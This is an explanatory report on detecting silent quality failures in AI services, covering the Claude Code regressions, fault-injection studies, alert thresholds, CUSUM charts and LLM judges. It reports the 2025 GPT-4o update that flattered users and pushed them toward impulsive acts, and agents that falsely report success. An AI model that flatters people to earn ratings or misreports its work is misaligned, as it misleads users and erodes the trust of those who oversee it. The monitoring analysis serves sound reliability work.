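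This code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and staff use, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. Anthropic was testing a different way of queuing messages on its internal servers, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tested external builds. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

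Anthropic calls stale sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) normally works in them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, he says he has 11 open, having recently closed dozens more, and estimates that he spends more time in stale sessions than in new ones. He is one heavy user, but anyone who works on several programs at once could easily have the same habit, and a test suite that always starts a fresh session will never cover it.

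Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations then in use. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

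Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or give the number of runs. A 3% drop is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of an unchanged agent, and testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models both lose about 3%. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the announced removal. The phrases this user listed are about being concise in general, not word counts, so Anthropic may well have removed the word limit and left older lines in place.

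Anthropic has promised to run a broad evaluation suite on each model for every system prompt change, continue ablations and add new tools for reviewing prompt edits. Any change that could reduce intelligence will get a soak period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. More employees will use the exact public build. The new prompt rules are well suited to problems like the length limit, since a broader suite found the drop it caused. Wider use of the public build is less suited to the caching bug, because testing external builds had already failed to expose it. A soak period with real customers, in which Anthropic compared resumed sessions with fresh ones, would have been more likely to expose the bug.

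Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the newer model raises on working code.

### Choices or failures?

The caching bug was an accident, but Anthropic chose the lower effort and the length limit, and it announced the effort change in the product. A reader could fairly object that these two changes were product decisions with a downside rather than silent failures.

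The objection is right about the effort setting. A component fails when it works worse than its makers intended, and this one worked as Anthropic intended, with a drawback that Anthropic had measured. It was a bad tradeoff, much like the accounting company's choice of a model that can't answer questions about foreign taxes. The length limit is different. Anthropic wanted shorter text without worse code, and its tests didn't find worse code. The code got worse anyway and no alert fired, so the limit counts as a silent partial failure even though it was deliberate.

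Users could hardly make this distinction. Each change affected different people on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A user who had dismissed the message about effort and then got worse code could not tell whether the setting or a bug was responsible. One Hacker News commenter, quoted by InfoQ, thought that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save money and used speed as an excuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such adjustments to an industry-wide shortage of computing power. Anthropic replies in general terms that it never intentionally degrades its models. Whatever the motive, shorter thinking does use less computing power, and a company facing a shortage has a reason to judge a small measured loss in quality acceptable.

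### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update whose fault some of the company's testers had partly noticed before release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

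OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing changes one by one against the old version can't reveal this kind of combined effect.

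The finished model then went through four kinds of review:

- Evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, and none of the evaluations that decided on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy.
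- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn. Users who enjoy flattery will reward it both in training and in the test, so agreement between the two was little evidence that the model had improved. The testers were the only reviewers whose judgement didn't depend on whether users felt pleased.

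OpenAI describes one launch in which testers' unease was justified, but nobody outside the company knows how often testers feel the same about updates that turn out fine, so this case doesn't prove that they should have a veto. The order of the rollout is easier to criticise, because the waiting period came after the full release. OpenAI went from a small test to all users in two days, then watched the results for another two. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, add sycophancy to its release evaluations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

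### Causing faults on purpose

The checks so far compare a new version with an old one, so they don't show what will happen when part of an unchanged system develops a fault. To find out, engineers use fault injection, which means causing a fault deliberately and watching its effects downstream. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live service. Network engineers have long tested software by dropping and delaying its messages, and some companies break parts of their live systems under controlled conditions, a practice called chaos engineering.

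The simplest test for the support assistant is to run 500 recorded questions twice, once with the current help pages and once with February's. The earlier example assumed that only 60% of answers based on an out-of-date index are good, and this test would measure the actual share.

The result could be much worse than 60% for questions whose answers have changed. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms where official guidance had reversed. They asked each model the question without a document and, where it answered correctly, asked again with a genuine but outdated one. GPT-5.5 abandoned its correct answer in 74 of 83 medical cases. With neutral wording, the old document overturned 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model, and an instruction to follow the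 document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Many support assistants have such an instruction so that they answer from the help pages and not from memory.

Putting dates on the documents did little. When the text stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model gave the right answer before and after that date in all 50 cases. A search step that favoured newer documents cut the error rate by only 4.6 to 10.0 points, and it needed accurate dates. For the accounting company, this suggests marking a page as superseded when the "cancel" button moves or, better, removing the page.

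In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied their own agent, which reads records of a computer's activity to find the process that caused a fault. Its harness truncated every long tool result at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs it truncated 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the fullest prompt took up under 6% of the space available. Data near the end of a result was lost most often. In the truncated results, one field reached the model 4.7% of the time and another 99.3%.

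The researchers repaired the harness, then put the defect back while holding everything else fixed. They had predicted that accuracy would fall when they reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the most useful list, but it didn't. The agent named the right process in all 15 runs, against 14 of 15 for the repaired version, because the culprit was so active that it also showed up elsewhere. But the typical run needed 76 tool calls instead of 53, an increase of 43%. An operator who checked only final answers would have missed the problem. In a harder case, where the evidence was in only one place, the repaired version was right in 3 of 6 runs and the defective one in none of 5. Those samples are too small to show how much the cut reduces accuracy.

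Agents can do better if the harness reports what it removed. In the coding-agent records behind *TurnCost* (2026), the agents' next step was to narrow the query after 76.9% of the truncation notices that included advice, compared with 44.0% of those that only marked the cut. When the loss goes unreported, an agent can waste a whole run. One agent in *CocoaBench* (2026) had to compare results from 47 research papers. It lost its early findings when its history grew too long, then fetched the same data repeatedly until the run stopped at turn 71.

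The best controlled comparison of faulty tool results is in Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026). Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks and spoiled one tool call in each faulty run. The tool returned either an explicit error or a plausible wrong value (a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, a list with one item missing, or a field with different contents). The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of runs and wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs when the tool worked properly. If they report problems at that rate regardless of whether the value is wrong, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values, since (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44.

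Neither extra reasoning nor an instruction to check every result improved fault detection. Across all fault types, the detection rate was 9.3 points lower for models with extra reasoning than for their counterparts without it. In the one pair of models where Kraishan added the instruction, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The agents in this test mostly reacted to error messages and not to the content of the result, though stronger models than these six may do better.

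Explicit errors can still lead to a silent failure for the user. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with faults modelled on bug reports from 1,774 public tool servers, and 71% of the injected faults were plain error messages. The agents still completed 88% to 97% of their tasks, against 95% to 100% without faults, but an LLM judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. An operator who counted completed tasks would have seen a drop of only a few percentage points. A model with 120 billion weights was no more robust than one with 20 billion.

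Fault injection also lets a team check a repair against the identical fault. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built a tool for this with 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the models they tested, gave these results before and after they added automatic retries:

| Injected fault | Error message? | Passes out of 10 | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|
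| Timeout | Yes | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| Permission denied | Yes | 3 | 10 |
| Out-of-date value | No | 4 | 3 |
| Two contradictory values | No | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | No | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | No | 1 | 2 |

Differences of one or two passes mean little here, because the same agent without retries passed 77 scenarios in one round and 72 in another. The large gains are partly due to the test design. The tool spoils only one chosen response, so a second attempt gets the real one, whereas a real permission problem would not go away. But the main contrast arises because a retry starts only when something signals an error, and an out-of-date population figure doesn't.

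Fault-injection tests can mislead if the fault never occurs. *Harness or Model?* (2026) retracts a conclusion that truncating tool results didn't matter. The researchers had lowered the limit on the length of tool results and seen no effect, but their records kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether any result had reached the limit. Iannillo and colleagues checked their 450 fault-injection runs and found that no fault had occurred in 55 of them. Excluding those runs increased the measured drop in score from 60% to 67%.

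Testers can also be too quick to blame the model. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on an injected falsehood and evidence against it appeared. In 27 of them, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the falsehood. The agent had no contradiction to ignore at that point, so the better repair may be to show it the evidence sooner, for example by having the support assistant's tool send the total number of invoices along with the first 50.

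Teams can also use injected faults to test their detectors. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, built a test system with six components and injected 23 faults, running each 100 times with and without a safeguard. One safeguard was a set of automatic quality checks between components. A check after retrieval required the documents to be similar enough to the question, and another after the model tested whether the answer agreed with the documents. Together, the checks caught 73% of the silent faults before the output reached the user and added a median of 120 milliseconds per request.

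In the slides for their talk at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Paul and Nandy state that any single safeguard cuts repair time by at most 40%. In the paper, 40% is the largest share of failure types that any one safeguard addresses. The slides also mention "matched incident cohorts", but the paper describes only the test system. One of the real incidents in the paper can't have happened as told. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programs and then failed an equality test, but those are the same number in the 64-bit format that both programming languages normally use.

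The 73% is therefore best read as a result for one test system, with faults that the checks' designers chose themselves. Where speed matters, Paul and Nandy recommend running the checks in the background and using them to trigger alerts. They don't report how often the checks flagged good answers.

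## Setting alert thresholds, and why they stay quiet

Once a team has a metric, someone must decide how bad a reading has to be before it triggers an alert. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), an interview study of people who run machine-learning systems, one engineer said, "No one knows how to set those predicate values", where a predicate is the condition that turns a metric into an alert. Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for keeping large services running, has a good method for setting alerts on failed requests, but that method is hard to adapt to bad answers.

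### Error budgets

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for the share of events that go well over a set period, such as 99.9% of requests in 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. The support assistant handles 3 million requests in 30 days, so its budget would be 3,000 failures.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* rejects the obvious rule of alerting whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%, because ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of the month's error budget. A team could receive 144 such alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its target.

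Google recommends alerting on the burn rate instead, which is the actual error rate divided by the rate the budget allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. Google suggests paging somebody when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour (a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 hours ÷ 1 hour = 14.4) or 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6). Using 10% in three days (a burn rate of 1) only creates a ticket for the next working day. Each rule must also hold over a shorter recent window, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

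This works well if the faulty copy of the help-page index crashes. The 4% of requests it handles then fail, the burn rate is 40, and the average error rate over the last hour passes 1.44% after about 22 minutes. If the copy serves old pages instead, every request succeeds and the burn rate stays at zero, however long the fault lasts.

A bad event in this method doesn't have to be a failed request, though. Google applies the method to any ratio of good events to total events, and some teams Shankar and Garcia interviewed had quality objectives, such as 95% accuracy for an image classifier. So the accounting company could set a target of 90% good answers, which gives a budget of 10% bad ones.

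The usual settings would still miss the fault. Bad answers rise from 8% to 9.28%, which moves the burn rate from 0.8 to 0.93, below even the ticket level. The one-hour page could never fire, because a burn rate of 14.4 would require 144% of answers to be bad. Google mentions the same problem. At a 90% target, a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so the page at 2% never goes off. Burn-rate alerts suit services that use almost none of their budget on an ordinary day, but the support assistant uses 80% of its budget when nothing is wrong.

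Microsoft's records suggest how much operational alerts miss in practice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in the company's generative-AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. One monitor shown in the paper raises an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour, so even the crash of the support assistant's index copy would barely reach the threshold.

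Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified by hand, 14.5% were cases of "invalid inference", in which the service returned a result without an error but the result was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these. Silent failures don't explain the whole gap between 38.3% and 13.7%. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service.

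### A threshold for answer quality

Suppose the accounting company measures answer quality and sets its alert threshold at 90% because that seems like the least it should accept. The fault lowers the share of good answers from 92% to 90.72%, so the alert would never fire, even if the company could judge all 100,000 answers a day. At that volume, chance typically moves the daily figure by less than a tenth of a point, so the company could set the threshold much closer to the normal 92%. An alert at 91.5% would catch the fault on its first day and practically never go off by accident.

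Judging every answer is usually too expensive, so the company judges a random 500 a day. Now chance matters. The standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share, is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.0121,

or 1.21 percentage points. A common convention in industrial quality control puts the line three standard errors from normal, which here is about 88.4%. If the daily results follow a bell curve, a healthy service falls below that line with a probability of 0.135% a day, or about once in 740 days. (The true figure is somewhat worse, because bad answers are rare enough to make the curve lopsided.)

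With the fault, the daily results average 90.72%, with a slightly larger standard error of 1.30 points. The alert line is 1.82 standard errors below that average, so the chance of an alert is about 3.5% a day and the average wait for one is 29 days. By then, users have received about 37,000 extra bad answers. Patil's claim that these failures last for weeks is therefore plausible even for a company that measures quality daily and follows a standard rule.

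A stricter line would shorten the wait, but it would also produce more false alarms:

| Line, below normal | False alarms from one check | False alarms from 1,000 checks | Chance of catching the fault each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error (90.8%) | One in 6 days | 159 a day | 52% | 2 days |
| 2 standard errors (89.6%) | One in 44 days | 23 a day | 19% | 5 days |
| 3 standard errors (88.4%) | One in 740 days | 1.35 a day | 3.5% | 29 days |

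Google judges an alert partly by its precision, the share of alerts that point to something significant, and its recall, the share of significant events that trigger an alert. If the support assistant develops two faults of this size a year, a threshold of two standard errors also produces about eight false alarms, so one alert in five is real. At three standard errors, four in five are real. According to Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, nobody can have perfect precision, perfect recall and instant detection without getting too many alerts.

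Two standard errors is a good alert threshold for a team with a single metric of answer quality, because finding the fault in five days instead of 29 is worth eight wasted investigations a year. But few teams have only one metric. If the support assistant runs on 100 servers and its engineers watch ten readings on each, they have 1,000 checks, and even at three standard errors they get more than one false alarm a day on average.

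### Alert fatigue

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes machine-learning systems at Meta whose models take in tens of thousands of features, meaning separate input values such as whether a user has muted the sound. The company encouraged engineers to set an alert for any feature whose share of filled-in values dropped by more than 30%. That threshold is loose enough to miss the support assistant's missing country field, where the drop is 4%. Even so, engineers silenced the alerts because they produced too many false positives. Some got better results by adjusting each threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

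Shankar and colleagues give several reasons. With that many features, a few are always broken, and a model often predicts just as well without them. Many features are also nearly identical, such as whether somebody watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so one bug can set off many alerts. And people behave differently on weekends and big shopping days, so comparing today's data with yesterday's turns up differences that don't indicate a fault.

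Their replacement, called GATE, alerts on groups of features that move together. It compares each day with several individual earlier days, so a Monday can match a previous Monday. On two Instagram datasets, with the methods set to catch 90% of the bad days, GATE's precision averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The gain was larger on the dataset with fewer bad days, which is more typical. Each dataset covered only about a month, too short to show how the method handles yearly events such as Christmas.

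Shankar and Garcia heard similar complaints elsewhere. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could recall only one in years that had required getting up at night. Another said that new colleagues "freak out" in their first two turns on call, so the team has them shadow someone until they know the patterns. Experienced engineers preferred to see every alert and do the filtering themselves. This can work as long as those engineers stay. When people silence the alerts instead, they miss even the faults that cross a threshold.

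Some companies have begun to filter alerts automatically. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a cloud system in which more than ten thousand rules produced about 300,000 alerts a day. A learned filter cut this by 95%, which still left about ten a minute, and another program then picked out those that needed an engineer. The tool also proposed over 300 changes to the rules. Engineers adopted nearly 100, and refining the rules removed more than 50,000 false alarms a day. Repairing a bad rule seems safer than filtering its output, since any filter can discard a real alert. One company in Shankar and Garcia's study was working on a model that would show or hide each alert based on how often engineers had acted on that type before. Such a model would hide a real alert if earlier alerts of that type had long been false.

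Newer studies still report problems with alerts. Chen and colleagues found that monitors at Microsoft had a false-alarm rate of 11.0% for generative-AI services and 3.8% for other services. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which reported trouble with thresholds or alert quality. More than 15 offered remedies, but the review lists the balance between sensitivity and false alarms as an open problem. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, only nine had tested it in live production and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

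### Adding up small shortfalls

The three-standard-error check wastes information because it starts afresh every morning. One day at 90.7% means little, but ten such days in a row are strong evidence. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, uses that evidence by keeping a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (92 − xₜ) / 1.21 − k)

Here xₜ is the percentage of good answers in day t's sample, and dividing by 1.21 expresses the shortfall in standard errors. Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps ordinary dips from accumulating. The total S can't fall below zero, so a run of good days can't mask a later decline. The chart signals when S exceeds a limit h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

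Suppose the samples on the first three days of the fault are 91.0%, 89.6% and 92.4%. The first is 0.82 standard errors below normal, so after subtracting the allowance of 0.5, the total is 0.32. The second is 1.98 below normal, which adds 1.48 and brings the total to 1.80. The third is above normal and reduces the total to 0.97. All three samples stay above the 88.4% line. On average, the fault lowers each day's sample by 1.28 points, or 1.06 standard errors. Subtracting the allowance leaves 0.56 a day, so the total should reach 5 in nine or ten days.

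A table in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, supports this estimate. It gives an average wait of 10.38 samples for a drop of exactly one standard error at the same settings, and the support assistant's fault is slightly bigger. The chapter also gives the average time between false alarms in either direction, which is 465 samples for the CUSUM and 370 for the ordinary three-standard-error chart. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the formula for the 370 as 1 / (2 × 0.00135), where 0.00135 is the chance of a false alarm on each side. A company that only wants to know about declines gets half as many false alarms, about one every 930 days with the CUSUM and one every 740 days with the ordinary chart.

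So the CUSUM finds the fault in about a third of the time the ordinary chart takes, with slightly fewer false alarms. The table lists a wait of 44 samples for the ordinary chart, longer than the 29 days calculated above, partly because the table assumes that daily results don't become more variable during the fault.

The chart has to be tuned to a particular size of drop. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the drop one wants to catch, which gives the shortest average wait of any chart with the same false-alarm rate. Smaller drops take much longer to detect. If the fault hit 2% of requests instead of 4%, the drop would be about half a standard error, for which the table gives an average wait of 38 samples. For a sudden drop of three standard errors, the ordinary chart is faster, at 2.00 samples against 2.57, so many operators run both charts.

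The textbook chapter also describes a head start. After a repair, the operator sets the total to half the limit instead of zero, in case the repair hasn't worked. This cuts the average wait to detect a drop of one standard error from 10.38 samples to 6.35, while the time between false alarms shrinks only from 465 samples to 430. A head start would also suit the days after a release, when a new fault is most likely.

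Adding up readings over time can't make up for a poor measurement. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares ways of detecting, fragment by fragment, where a model's answer starts to contain made-up content. At equal false-alarm rates, using a better score for each fragment cut the detection delay by 12.9 fragments, and adding up the scores instead of applying a plain threshold cut it by another 4.5. A metric can even move the wrong way. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), scores for coherence and stability didn't fall as accuracy fell, because the failing model's replies became more alike and still read smoothly. A chart set to alert when those scores drop would miss the failure. Accuracy in that study also fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation, before a detector could have established a baseline. The function in Wu's agent that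 had never worked is similarly hard to detect, because a chart that uses the broken state as its baseline has no decline to add up.

The biggest practical cost is false signals from ordinary shifts in traffic. The support assistant's 92% is an average over easy and hard questions. Say that 70% of questions are about invoices, where 95% of answers are good, and 30% are about tax, where 85% are. At the end of the tax year, the share of tax questions rises to 40%, and the overall figure becomes

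0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91%.

Every component works as well as before, yet the CUSUM would signal after about two weeks. The quoted false-alarm figures don't include this kind of alarm, because they assume that a healthy service always has the same average. Nine of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report difficulty recognising or measuring real drift, which seasonal variation and noise can resemble. The company can avoid this false alarm by calculating the good-answer rate for each type of question and combining the rates in the usual 70:30 proportions. It then needs a reliable program to sort questions by type, and that program can also fail silently.

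An opinion piece in UX Magazine goes further, arguing that AI teams should give up threshold-based alerting. One of its reasons is that there is no universal threshold for correctness, which is true but matters less than it seems, since a CUSUM needs only the service's own normal level and a tolerable rate of false alarms. The article's alternative sorts behaviour into categories such as "transient spikes" and "sustained degradation", which also requires drawing a boundary between them. Its other objection, that averages hide gradual decline, is harder to answer.

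### Faults that an average hides

If the router always sends the same 200 users to the faulty index copy, only 60% of their answers are good, but an alert on the service's average takes as long to fire as it would if the fault were spread evenly across users. An alert on each slice, or subset of traffic, can fire much sooner.

Suppose the index has 25 copies, each serving 200 users. If the company draws its daily sample of 500 answers evenly, it gets 20 from each copy. A healthy copy averages 18.4 good answers out of 20, and the faulty one averages 12. The company sets an alert for any copy with 12 or fewer good answers. Healthy copies trigger it so rarely that all 25 together would produce a false alarm only about once in 450 days. The faulty copy triggers it on 58% of days, so the company finds the fault in under two days on average, compared with ten for the CUSUM, without judging any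 more answers than before.

This depends on choosing the right slices. If the company divides its users into 25 groups by signup date, and the 200 affected users are scattered evenly among them, every group falls only to 90.72%. The first of the 25 alerts would go off after about 160 days on average, far later than a single alert on the whole service. The slices should therefore follow the components, such as index copies, server pools and model versions, and the conditions that change how a component behaves. In the Claude Code caching bug, the useful slice would have been sessions resumed after an hour. In 2025, when some Claude requests went to the wrong servers, it would have been the server pool.

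Results can also be usefully divided by type of task, as He, Wen and colleagues found in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026). They sent the same test questions to competing companies that host the same open models. One company's copy of Llama 3.3 70B was close to the others on knowledge questions but much worse on multi-step reasoning, so a customer who checked it only with factual questions would have thought it was healthy. Across 11 hosts of that model, accuracy on a small set of math problems ranged from 40% to 75%, while all nine hosts tested on text classification scored 100%.

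Nobody knows beforehand where a fault will concentrate, so a careful team slices in many ways at once. With 40 groupings of 25 slices each, the support assistant has 1,000 slice alerts and, at the strict threshold of 12 out of 20, a tolerable false alarm rate of about one every 11 days. Combining groupings, however, can create more slices than the sample can cover. For example, combining index copy and sign-up date makes 625 slices, and a sample of 500 answers can't put even one in each.

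Google has the same difficulty with small services. If a service with a 99.9% target gets ten requests an hour, one failure is a 10% error rate for that hour and uses 13.9% of the month's error budget, so it pages someone immediately. Google suggests combining related small services, but warns that the complete failure of one may then not register as significant. It also suggests adding artificial requests, but these hide the failure if they succeed while real requests fail.

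Monitoring can combine slices with running totals, but the limit is no easier to choose. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM to monitor disease-prediction models for growing gaps in error between patient groups, and tried limits of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations over 48 runs. Higher limits gave fewer false alarms but later detection, and no limit caught the change in every run. The highest limit produced no false alarms in one patient population, but *KAISEN* warns against choosing it for that reason, because a degraded model keeps scoring patients until the alarm comes. It recommends no default. A hospital would have to decide how many false alarms its staff can review, then set the limit using data from its own patients from a period when the model was known to work.

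## Measuring answer quality in the live service

A chart of good answers is only as reliable as the judgments of which answers are good. To get those judgments, the accounting company can send test questions with known answers through the real service, have an LLM judge (a language model that scores another system's answers) grade a sample of traffic, pay people to grade a sample, or record what users do after reading an answer.

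| Method | Cost | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | Low | Minutes to hours | Faults that depend on a user's history, account or server |
| LLM judge on sampled traffic | One model call per answer | Minutes to hours | Errors that its scoring rule doesn't cover |
| Human review | Minutes of skilled work per answer | Days | Faults too small or rare for a small sample |
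| Task outcomes | Low once the company records them | Days to weeks | Users who give up or believe a wrong answer |

### Getting the verdicts

Fixed test prompts are cheap because the company writes the correct answers only once. Asking the same questions every day also keeps scores from shifting with the mix of easy and hard questions. But running a large set can cost too much for a small project. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five hosted models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

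A company could easily pay that, but its test prompts may never reach the fault. If the router assigns each user to one of the 25 index copies, the company's test account always reaches the same copy, which has only a 1 in 25 chance of being the faulty one. If the router picks a copy at random, hourly tests have a 62% chance of reaching the faulty copy on a given day, and even then only a question about a changed page reveals the fault. The company therefore has to send the questions directly to every copy, as with the dated test page.

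An LLM judge reads real traffic, so it can find faults that nobody wrote a test for, but those faults may still go unreported. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests generated by a script, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

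The judge had flagged many problems of this kind. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or the order confirmation. But its scoring rule had only three headings (the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization), so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent hung or broke a fixed rule, so its 100% pass rate was an operational metric.

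The "one in five" in the title is a rough figure because it pools batches in which reviewers counted different things. The kinds of error are more informative than this figure. The judge was better at catching errors visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language, than errors that appear only when a reader compares several turns, such as an item in the cart that nobody ordered. The support assistant's judge should therefore see the whole conversation and the tool results.

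Human review catches more of these errors, but it's slow. At three minutes an answer, grading 500 a day takes 25 hours, more than three people's full-time work. To save effort, some teams send only disputed cases to their best reviewers. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), an LLM judge and a person each label every sampled conversation, and a stronger reviewer settles disagreements. The person can't see the judge's verdict, so they can't defer to it. If both make the same mistake, though, the wrong label stands.

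Individual verdicts from a judge model are unreliable. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency, where a person audited 21 verdicts from a very large judge model and found about 76% of them sound. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 90%. In one case, the judge had failed an answer that matched the recorded solution almost word for word. The team acts on averages for each application, and changes its help documents because of a single verdict only if a person confirms it.

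A small conventional classifier can be better than an LLM judge at choosing which conversations people should review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested both on detecting when agents wrongly report success. For the same amount of human review, the classifier found four to eight times as many of these cases as the judge. It took about 1 millisecond per conversation, against 4,000 for the judge. Neither was precise enough to work without human review. These results come from benchmarks, and a classifier trained on one set of agents may do worse on another.

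The assistant's closing message can be false, which is a reason to measure outcomes from the company's own records instead. If a user asks how to cancel an invoice, the database shows whether they cancelled it within the hour. The company can also count users who ask the same question again within a week, or support cases that staff have to reopen. These measures don't need a judge to grade answers, but they arrive late and don't identify the faulty component. They can also mislead, because a user who is wrongly told "You have no such invoice" may believe it and never come back, so the case looks resolved.

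### How many answers it takes

Suppose the company suspects that quality fell last month and wants to compare answers from before and after. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of answers it must grade in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

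Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of good answers before and after, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The top of the fraction measures the noise in the two samples. For the overall drop from 92% to 90.72%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0842) / 0.0128² ≈ 7,560.

At 500 answers a day, grading takes 15 days for each period. A company that already has a precise figure for its normal rate needs to grade only about 3,700 new answers, because all the uncertainty is in the new sample. This is partly why comparing a running total with a well-established baseline can detect a change sooner.

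If the company looks only at the users of the faulty index copy, the share of good answers falls from 92% to 60%, and

n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.24) / 0.32² ≈ 24.

One affected user sends almost that many requests in a day. The approximation is crude for such a small sample, but checking even 50 answers would take very little work. As with slice alerts, the hard part is knowing which users to look at.

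These figures assume perfect grading. Suppose instead that an LLM judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If b is the true share of bad answers, the share it reports is

r = 0.8b + 0.1(1 − b).

On an ordinary day b is 8%, but the judge reports 15.6%. During the fault b is 9.28% and the judge reports 16.5%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two periods from 1.28 points to 0.90 and add noise. With the reported shares, the required sample rises to about 26,300 answers in each period, or about 57 within the affected slice.

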